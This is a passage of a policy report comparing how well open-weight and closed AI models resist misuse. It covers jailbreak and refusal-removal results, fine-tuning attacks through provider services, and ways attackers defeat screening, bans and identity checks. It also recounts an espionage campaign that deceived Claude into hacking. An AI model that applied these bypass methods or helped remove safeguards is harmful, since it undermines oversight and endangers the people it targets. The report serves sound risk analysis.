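
Some closed models are no better protected than open ones. UK AISI's experts broke the safeguards on open models about as quickly as those on the less well-defended closed models. If a closed model's safeguards already fail within minutes, publishing its weights mainly removes the developer's ability to monitor users and fix flaws.

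### Open and closed models side by side

Three organisations compared the safeguards of Z.ai's open models with those of American closed models in 2026. One of them, the safety non-profit SaferAI, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cybersecurity and biology that could serve good or harmful purposes. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

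The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 with 30 cyber requests that had an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The testers then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and picked the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. A person who uses a public jailbreak to get past a model's refusals may therefore get worse help than the model could give.

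CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious purpose. The model never refused, though each task could run to 300 turns. This probably explains why SaferAI saw no refusals. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work, and criminals don't have to state their intentions.

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the models answer, not how useful their answers would be.

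Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 from September 2026 is the most informative of the three comparisons because it used several techniques that require different kinds of access. Fasano and colleagues gave only a range in their summary. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the individual results, each from 50 attempts in a simulated setting:

| What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude, through its API |
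|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 64% | refused |
| A control over the model's output that Claude's API does not offer | 92% | impossible |
| Weights with the refusals removed | 100% | impossible |

Only the top row compares the two models under the same attack. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, chose the techniques, and they were simple. Even for these techniques, 50 attempts cannot rule out a small failure rate. A model that failed 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of no failures in 50 attempts. The ban calculation shows what a patient attacker with several accounts could do with a 5% chance of success. But 64% is too high for luck to explain the gap between the two models.

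Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of processor time, worth roughly $4,400, to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200. Others put altered versions online within days of the release.

These costs are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's, but the difference is still large. An attacker might spend more than $14,000 on a jailbreak for Fable 5 and lose it as soon as Anthropic fixes the flaw, while spending $1,200 on GLM-5.3 permanently removes most of its refusals. However, a jailbreak for the weakest closed models costs about $140, which is less than removing GLM-5.3's refusals yourself.

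### Weak training or open weights

Much of the gap between Z.ai's models and Claude has little to do with publishing weights. Sending GLM-5.3 ordinary messages doesn't require the weights, so its 64% mostly reflects how Z.ai trained it, as does the fact that GLM-5.2 will build exploits. Z.ai could have trained both models to refuse more, and a closed developer could have trained its model just as badly, as Gemini 3 Pro's record on persuasion suggests. The 92% and 100% results depend much more on openness, because the techniques behind them need controls that a closed developer can withhold but that anyone running the model themselves has.

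In CAISI's comparison, testers ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers with only its built-in refusals, as a self-hosting user would. They reached the American models through services with the developers' classifiers switched on. The difference in results therefore comes from both Z.ai's training and the lack of outside safeguards around a downloaded model. CAISI treats its GLM-5.2 results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not test a copy with the refusals removed.

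Weak training makes an open model look worse beside Claude, but it can make the added risk of openness smaller. Here are some invented success rates for harmful requests to two models:

| | Closed, with all safeguards | Downloaded, refusals intact | Downloaded, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully guarded model | 5% | 20% | 95% |
| Carelessly guarded model | 60% | 65% | 95% |

Publishing the model raises the success rate by as much as 90 percentage points if its developer guarded it carefully, but by no more than 35 if the developer was careless. The careless developer's model has already done more harm before publication, so there is less protection left to remove. Once copies without refusals are easy to find, the two published models are equally likely to help, and the careful developer's safeguards protect only against people who use the original version.

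None of the three organisations reported testing the same model both on a well-guarded service and on a user's own machine. CAISI avoided Z.ai's own service and warned that tests there might give different results, especially tests of safeguards.

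## Fine-tuning closed models through the developer's own service

Some closed developers sell fine-tuning services that let customers change a model's behaviour without holding its weights. If attackers can use such a service to remove a model's refusals, closed access protects people less than jailbreak tests suggest. In 2025, FAR.AI showed that attackers could do this to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at an average cost of about $50. But the altered copy stays on the provider's computers, and by late 2026 developers rarely offered fine-tuning for their strongest models.

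### How a fine-tuning service works

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort claims the way its staff do. It uploads past claims, each paired with the right decision. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. The service trains a copy of the model on these examples, which takes minutes to hours. The company then gets the name of its private copy, not a file, and uses that name to send it requests over the internet.

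The provider can refuse a customer or screen the data before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes software that checks the training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and cancels the job if it finds anything too severe. After training, Microsoft tests the fine-tuned model in simulated conversations and withholds it if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test covering 13 categories. One covers instructions for illegal acts in general, but none is specifically about weapons or hacking.

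The provider keeps control of a fine-tuned model after the customer starts using it. It can filter requests and answers, close the customer's account, or delete the model. None of these controls apply to someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights on their own machine.

### Removing refusals through the service

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overrode many of an OpenAI model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20. The model then helped with requests unlike anything in the examples, such as writing malware. Stanford HAI (2024), in a policy brief on the study, concluded that the training had exposed harmful behaviour previously hidden by the model's refusals, rather than adding any. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts that another group removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. It also notes that even harmless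 training data can weaken refusals, so an honest insurance company might weaken them by accident.

Providers later added more screening, so these early results are weak evidence about newer services. In February 2025, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) reported FAR.AI's tests of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. The researchers scored each answer's harmfulness from 0% to 100%, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything and none scored above 6%, but afterwards they rarely refused and all scored over 80%.

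*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), FAR.AI's fuller paper that July, added newer models and got close to the maximum score on every one it tested fully. A fine-tuning job on a closed model took 1.5 to 4 hours on average. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, took ten minutes of the researchers' time and less than an hour in total. Several strong prompt-only jailbreaks scored below 60%, while the best fine-tuning attacks scored 80% or more.

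The altered models mostly kept their general ability. Three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well on a broad knowledge test as they had before fine-tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. But the harmfulness score does not measure whether an answer is correct, so the study shows only that the models began complying with harmful requests.

The price is surprisingly low compared with the $1,200 that Anthropic estimated an experienced team would need to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but closed access did not make this step expensive in 2025. It did limit who could use the altered model. FAR.AI never had the weights of its version of GPT-4o, so nobody could publish them for others to download. An attacker could sell access to an altered copy, but every customer would depend on an account that the provider could close.

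### The missing filter on answers

OpenAI screened the training data, as did Amazon, which offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku. FAR.AI got past both screens. Google's service did not screen the data. According to Murphy and colleagues, a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they reported in February. They wrote that developers "barely seem to be even trying to defend their fine-tunable models".

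This result is a problem for the argument that closed models are safer because of the defences around them. In early 2025, these companies apparently had no effective filter between the fine-tuned copies and their users.

A filter would not have stopped every attack. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Danny Halawi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to get past a four-layer defence of GPT-4 that included classifiers on its answers. When Murphy and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-4, Halawi's produced a significantly less harmful model. Hiding an attack from a filter may therefore make the resulting model less useful to the attacker, though this is one comparison on an old model.

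OpenAI now has stronger filters, but they may not cover fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that rate the risk of each request, and a customer who keeps sending risky ones can lose access. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with GPT-5, but the models it offers for fine-tuning on its own platform are older. It says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models but doesn't say whether those checks include these classifiers.

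### Stricter screening

*Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI rejected a whole fine-tuning job if its filters flagged a single example, and that these filters blocked the paper's early jailbreak attempts. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that month, one customer complained that OpenAI had rejected harmless data as unsafe, and another said it had blocked a data set it had accepted a month earlier. OpenAI does seem to have tightened its checks, though there is no evidence that FAR.AI's work was the cause.

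*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes a basic weakness in screening. Training data can look harmless and still do damage, and the resulting model can behave well in the provider's tests and badly later. An attacker can also keep trying. Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail its checks, and it tells the customer which kinds of harm it found. This is fair to legitimate customers, but it also makes failed attempts cheap for an attacker who can keep opening accounts.

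### Which closed models customers can fine-tune

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared what the leading developers offered. Most of the closed models on its list were old or small. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model. A year later the choice looked different:

| Developer | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
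| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini | GPT-4.1 models, for existing customers only; GPT-5 through Microsoft, for approved customers |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, including 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Claude through Amazon, model unclear |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027. On 14 January it will shut down GPT-4.1 and the copies that customers have fine-tuned from it. OpenAI gives no safety reason in its timeline, so the closure may be purely commercial. The shutdown will still remove from OpenAI's platform any copy of GPT-4.1 that has lost its safeguards through fine-tuning, including copies that OpenAI never detected.

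GPT-5 is the most capable OpenAI model in the table. Microsoft (2026) made fine-tuning for the model generally available in May, nine months after GPT-5's release, but customers have to apply for access.

Google's offer is the most generous, though it was shrinking for part of 2026. In April, a customer who relied on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that Google would shut that model down in June and had no newer one he could fine-tune. Google opened three Gemini 3 models to fine-tuning in October and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The notes from that autumn don't mention fine-tuning for the stronger Gemini 4 models.

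The evidence on Anthropic is limited. Tessl, a software vendor, wrote in 2026 that Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Claude, but did not name a model.

### Why the choice of model matters more than screening

A developer that offers only a weak model for fine-tuning limits the damage even if all its checks fail. Suppose 100 attackers try to remove a model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service, and screening stops 80 of them. If the developer offers its newest model, which raises each attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the remaining 20 carry out an average of two extra successful attacks. If it offers an older model that raises the chance by only one point, the average falls to 0.2. To get the same reduction while offering the newest model, the developer would have to stop 98 of the 100 attackers.

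Developers also don't need to tell attackers from honest customers to choose which model to offer for fine-tuning. An attacker has little reason to trick OpenAI into giving him a GPT-4.1 with weaker safeguards if he can download a better model whose safeguards somebody has already removed.

This protection is weaker at Google. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes the model as "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models", although Google has a commercial interest in saying so. Google released the model on 2 September, about 11 weeks before customers could fine-tune it. At the same time, it released a second version, tuned to find and fix software flaws, only to governments and trusted testers, according to The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026). Google therefore depends on its other checks to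 stop customers from training the general version towards the restricted version's skills.

### What the customer gets

Fine-tuning through a closed service can teach a model new skills as well as change what it is willing to do. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which, after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, achieved the best score at the time on a test of repairing real software. Google Cloud also offers training by trial and error, in which the customer supplies a program that scores the model's attempts. This suits tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code.

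Teaching a model a dangerous skill would usually take far more material on the subject than removing its refusals does, which gives the provider more chances to notice. Services also tend to train a small set of added weights instead of changing all the model's weights, and Google notes that changing all of them can work better for very complex tasks. Someone who has the weights can use either method if they can afford the computing. FAR.AI's tests don't show how much dangerous skill a customer could add, because they measured only willingness and general knowledge.

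Some companies fine-tune open models for their customers. Microsoft does this for Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. Some of these services let customers download the fine-tuned model, and customers can then do anything with it that they could do with published weights. The company can check only the training data and the finished model, and an attacker who wants to avoid those checks can rent servers and train the model without the service. So these services mainly help people who lack the skill or patience to do the training themselves.

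| | Closed model, fine-tuned by a service | Open model, fine-tuned by a service and downloaded | Open model, fine-tuned privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | if the attacker gets past the checks | if the attacker gets past the checks | yes |
| New skills | some | yes | yes |
| Secrecy | no | only after the download | yes |
| Permanent copy | no | yes | yes |
| Free of filters and bans | no | after the download | yes |

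A closed fine-tuning service reduces the added risk of publishing a model's weights only if the developer offers the service for that model. In the invented example near the start of this report, publishing the weights raised the share of successful attempts by 76 percentage points, to 90%. If every attacker could first remove the refusals through a fine-tuning service, 63% of attempts would already succeed under closed access, and publication would add only 27 points. If the developer doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, publication still adds the full 76 points. Google doesn't appear to let customers fine-tune its Gemini 4 models.

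## Monitoring, account bans and withdrawing a model

A developer that keeps its model closed can still act after its safeguards fail. It can look for misuse, ban the accounts responsible, fix the weakness that allowed it, or switch the model off for everyone. A developer that publishes the weights gives up whatever protection these measures provide. Monitoring has exposed some serious operations, but often only after weeks, and banned users often find a way back. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if its monitoring looks effective.

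### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

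The hackers built a program that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also reported finding passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

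Anthropic eventually detected the group because its activity was so persistent. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and sharing what it learned with the authorities. By then the hackers had probably passed some of their access to other teams, which closing accounts could not undo.

The campaign is evidence for both sides. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop a state-sponsored group from using a closed model against real targets, but Anthropic caught the group, and some victims learned of the attack as a result. According to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*, the security analyst Michal Wozniak dismissed the episode as exaggerated and called it advanced automation. His criticism is about how intelligent the AI was, so it has less bearing on whether monitoring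 worked.

If the group had run an open model on its own servers, no AI company would have seen the requests. The targets would have had to find the break-ins from traces on their own networks, and investigators would have had no record linking the attacks to one another. The group could also have removed the model's refusals instead of inventing a cover story. The group presumably had the money for hardware, yet it chose Claude. Either it thought Claude was enough better than the open models of 2025 to justify the risk of exposure, or it didn't expect Anthropic to notice.

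### What monitoring found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them used both a closed model and self-hosted ones. A consultant in Bamako, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system could write an intelligence dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant.

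Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended his use of Claude for design work. But the finished system ran on local models on its owner's premises, so the ban did not affect it. Anthropic knew about the self-hosted part only because the consultant had used Claude to build it.

Monitoring can also reveal harm that no single request shows. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The deception became clear only when investigators looked at the whole operation. A model's refusals do little to prevent this kind of misuse, whether the model is open or closed.

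How much a discovery helps depends on when it comes:

| Operation | How far it had got when Anthropic stopped it |
|---|---|
| Platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | pilot stage |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 8,913 articles, few real readers |
| Hacking of European political groups and media | inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Guided-rocket software in Yemen | one test firing, which apparently failed |

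The group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude, so it could continue some of its work after the ban.

### How much goes unseen

Nobody knows what share of misuse closed developers detect. The cases in Anthropic's report were chosen because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of the total. Anthropic learned of two of the report's nine influence operations through tips, one from an investigative project and one from OpenAI. The project's tip concerned a Russian operation that already had a daily outlet on a radio station in the Central African Republic. In another case, a Chinese state security bureau used Claude to help monitor dissidents over many sessions, and no safeguard stopped it.

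Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the content of their requests. Companies use this to protect their secrets, as one platform serving virologists did, but it also hides misuse. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Closed access makes monitoring possible, but how much the developer can see depends on its contracts.

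Outsiders' discoveries could help estimate how much misuse a developer misses. Suppose journalists and police independently uncover 20 operations that used a certain model, and its developer had already caught five of them. That suggests the developer catches about a quarter of such operations, so if it has caught 50 in all, the total would be around 200. The real total is probably higher, because careless operators are easier for everyone to find. Developers would have to publish all their detections, including dull ones, before anyone could do this calculation with real numbers.

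Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case in which a rival company used answers from one of them to train its own model. This is encouraging, but Fable was available to the public for only about two months of the period the report covers.

### Getting back in after a ban

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic does not claim the scientists meant harm, since such work can also lead to vaccines.

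Anthropic banned the accounts, told governments and other AI companies, and helped to take down the relay network. The operator was back within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. He also programmed it to use a rival company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Resellers make it easier for banned users to return. They open accounts in bulk, often under false identities, and pass their customers' requests through them. One reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning one account barely disrupts such a business. A man producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts by himself. According to Anthropic, when it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's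 abilities, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. Alibaba publishes open models that compete with Claude, so Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation.

Other attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and bill the customer's account. A stolen key also hides the thief, because the requests appear to come from the key's owner. The hacker who attacked European political groups worked for a month using only stolen keys and mixed his requests with the owners' normal traffic. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, used one stolen key for about three weeks.

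The value of a ban depends on how long it keeps an attacker out compared with how long he works undetected. Suppose an attacker works for 30 days before each ban and needs five days to return. He is active 86% of the time. If the developer bans him after five days instead, he is active half the time. If he also needs 30 days to return, he is active only 14% of the time. These durations are invented, but the first pair resembles the worst cases in Anthropic's report. The percentages hold only if he waits to regain access to the same model rather than switching to another.

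Buying access from a reseller has its own dangers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to another model and stole their passwords.

### Identity checks and vetted customers

A developer can make bans last longer by checking who its users are. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling access or using it from a country it doesn't serve, it can require proof of identity, and it bans users who fail the check. This makes it harder to run thousands of throwaway accounts, but it doesn't stop a thief who uses the key of a real company that has already passed.

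Criminals also know how to get around identity checks. One group in the report automated the verification steps at online exchanges and marketplaces. It also lured people to fake verification pages, let them complete the real check, and then took over the session. Similar methods might work against an AI company's checks.

A stricter measure is to vet customers before giving them any access. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that a classifier cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher when both ask the same expert question. It called trusted-user programmes "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". In such a programme, the company can consider a person's employer, laboratory and reasons, while a classifier's output depends mostly on the request.

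Attackers can still steal a vetted customer's access keys. One criminal group broke into a company that supplies AI tools, stole its keys for several providers, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but failed to get it. The more restricted a model is, the more attackers will probably want to steal a vetted customer's access. But stealing access is much harder than downloading published weights, so publishing a model's weights gives up more protection if only vetted customers could use it before than if anyone could already use it through an API.

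### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

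The government was worried because researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic obeyed but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back worldwide the next day.

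In return for the US lifting restrictions on its advanced AI models, Anthropic agreed to conditions that included reporting malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department kept the power to restore the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and urged Europe to secure its own AI. Fear of being cut off could push some legitimate users towards open models.

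The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model worldwide at very short notice, but it is poor evidence that doing so prevents much harm. Anthropic knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result, and weaker models could match what this bypass unlocked. The shutdown also took Mythos away from partners who were using it to defend computer systems. Withdrawing a model would prevent more harm if no other model posed the same danger.

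A government cannot recall an open model with an order like this. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls have to work at other points.

### Patching

Developers of closed models more often patch a weakness than withdraw a whole model, but a patch also withdraws the old version from every user. Anthropic says the classifier it trained during Fable's suspension blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Fable's users got the new protection as soon as the model returned, and none could keep the old version.

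Retiring old models similarly closes gaps in protection. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's weaker and less protected models, because the classifiers on its stronger models blocked such work. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, he moved to Haiku 4.5, another weak model. A developer that protects its newest model but keeps selling older ones with fewer safeguards loses part of the advantage of closed access.

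### Open models that outlived their withdrawal

In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, from Hugging Face. The training data had included images of child sexual abuse, and people were using the model to make more. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

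People had downloaded the model more than six million times in the month before its removal, according to *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024), an article by two AI safety experts who had pressed Hugging Face about the model. It was still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it. By 7 September a community group had put a copy back on Hugging Face, and in November 2025 that copy's page showed 2.36 million downloads.

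Microsoft reacted faster but also failed to remove every copy of its model. It published VibeVoice, a model that imitates human speech, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code because people were using it in unintended ways. It also took down the weights of the largest version, but a user had uploaded a copy the day before, according to Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*. Another copy was still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

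Both models are small enough to run on a good home computer. A withdrawn model that needs eight expensive processors would have fewer users, but anyone with enough disk space could keep a copy for them.

### What hosting providers can restore

A hosting provider can ban customers and stop offering a model, as well as log and filter requests. Someone who uses an open model this way may have less privacy than he thinks. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person for what he believed was Kimi to analyse. Two AI companies could therefore see what he was doing. (Moonshot competes with Anthropic.)

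But a customer who leaves a hosting provider, or is banned by it, can use exactly the same open-weight model at another provider or on rented machines. With a closed model such as Claude, a banned user has to regain access by deception or theft, or settle for a different model.

The sites that distribute models have the same problem. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and moved them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

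If nine of ten hosting providers screened their customers well, a determined attacker would need to find only the tenth. Little public evidence exists on how many misusers would fail to switch providers, or on how carefully providers look for misusers.

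## Running a model at high volume on one's own hardware

Some harmful uses of a model are profitable only at high volume. A spammer may need to send a million messages to find a handful of victims, and someone looking for flawed software may have to check thousands of websites. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware avoids a closed service's fees, limits and bans but has to pay for the hardware. Computing is now so cheap that its cost seldom decides whether a bulk campaign is worth running. Replacing banned accounts can cost far more than the computing, so avoiding a service's scrutiny helps most with harmful campaigns that earn very little per message.

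### What the hardware costs

A model has to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. The memory it needs is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight, plus room for the text it is processing. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at two bytes each, or 4 or 5 GB when compressed to about half a byte each.

Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, ran a compressed version of Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a $2,000 consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The model produced up to 6,894 tokens a second when it handled many short requests at once. They found that compression lowered its scores on three general tests by about two percentage points.

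Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion weights, which take up about 743 GB of memory at one byte each. *GLM 5.2*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. A more compressed version of the model still takes up about 465 GB.

GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, falls between these two. The programmer jyn estimated in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026) that it needs $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware and would produce 20 to 45 tokens a second.

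| Model | Hardware | To buy | To rent, per hour | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | one RTX 5090 | $2,000 | $0.69–1.39 | up to 25 million tokens |
| GLM-5.3-flash | a powerful workstation | $5,000–15,000 | – | 70,000–160,000 tokens |
| GLM-5.2 | eight H200s | over $200,000 | $29–42 | about 2.5 million tokens |

The rental prices come from Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* and *GPU Cloud Pricing*, as of late 2026. The output figure for GLM-5.2 comes from *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8*, the page for a compressed version of the model. The makers of that version tested it with long prompts and only 16 requests at a time, so it would write short messages faster. The figures for GLM-5.3-flash are for a single user, and it too could produce more by handling several requests at once.

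Almost anyone can afford to run the small model, and jyn thinks an ordinary person's savings could cover the middle one. Few individuals could buy the hardware for GLM-5.2, but many could rent it for a day. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues considers novices with $30,000, who could rent it for about a month if they knew how to run it. Older processors are cheaper to buy. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware at $60,000 for a model with 235 billion weights and $240,000 for one with a trillion.

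Hardware is not always available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 every type of processor was sold out for short-term rental. Prices have kept rising since. Runpod charged $4.39 an hour for an H200 in July, according to *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026), a guide by its competitor Vast.ai. By late in the year, Runpod charged $5.29.

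### The price of a million messages

Suppose someone wants a million messages, and each one takes 250 tokens of instructions and 250 tokens of output. A busy RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B would finish them in about ten hours. Here is what they would cost, using the late-2026 rental prices and the API prices that Knoop and Holtmann recorded in January 2026:

| | Cost of a million messages |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one's own RTX 5090 | about 40 cents of electricity |
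| Qwen3-8B on a rented RTX 5090 | $7–14 |
| GPT-5 nano, through OpenAI's API | $113 |
| GPT-5 mini, through OpenAI's API | $563 |
| GLM-5.2 on eight rented H200s | up to $4,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, through Anthropic's API | $7,500 |

The fairest comparison is between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 nano, which Knoop and Holtmann consider similar in ability. Renting a card to run Qwen3-8B costs roughly a tenth as much as paying for GPT-5 nano, but saves only about $100 per million messages. Someone who bought the card would have to send about 18 million messages to recover its price.

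Self-hosting is cheap only while the hardware is busy, because a rented processor costs the same when it is idle. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) shows that an open model that looks cheaper than a commercial API at every level of use can be more expensive when it gets few requests. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) describes a processor that would have to produce at least 3.7 billion tokens a month to match the cost of an API charging $0.60 per million. The processor could produce only 288 million, or about 160 tokens a second while running, a small fraction of what Knoop and Holtmann got from their card.

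Self-hosting suits bulk messaging better than most lawful uses, because a spammer can queue a million messages and keep the hardware busy until they are all written, while a company's chatbot has to answer when customers write. Lawful users with enough traffic also save a lot. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that an assistant handling roughly ten million exchanges a year would cost about $6 million to run through a closed API and $200,000 on the company's own hardware, before paying engineers.

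### The cost of scrutiny

A closed provider's monitoring adds a cost that doesn't appear on the bill. If a replacement account costs A and lasts for B messages before the provider bans it, then

cost of scrutiny per message = A / B

Suppose an account costs $10 and is banned after 2,000 messages. Sending a million messages would then use up 500 accounts, which would cost $5,000 to replace, or half a cent per message. That is about 44 times the cost of generating the messages with GPT-5 nano. These values are invented, but if they are anywhere near right, someone who self-hosts saves far more by avoiding bans than through cheaper computing.

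Whether half a cent matters depends on what each message earns. If one in a million people who get a bulk message pays the sender $500, each message earns an average of 0.05 cents. The sender would lose money on the closed service but profit on their own hardware. If a tailored message persuades one person in a thousand to pay $500, each message earns an average of 50 cents, and scrutiny costs the sender only 1% of that. With these numbers, publishing the weights turns a loss into a profit only for campaigns that earn between about 0.001 and 0.5 cents per message after delivery costs.

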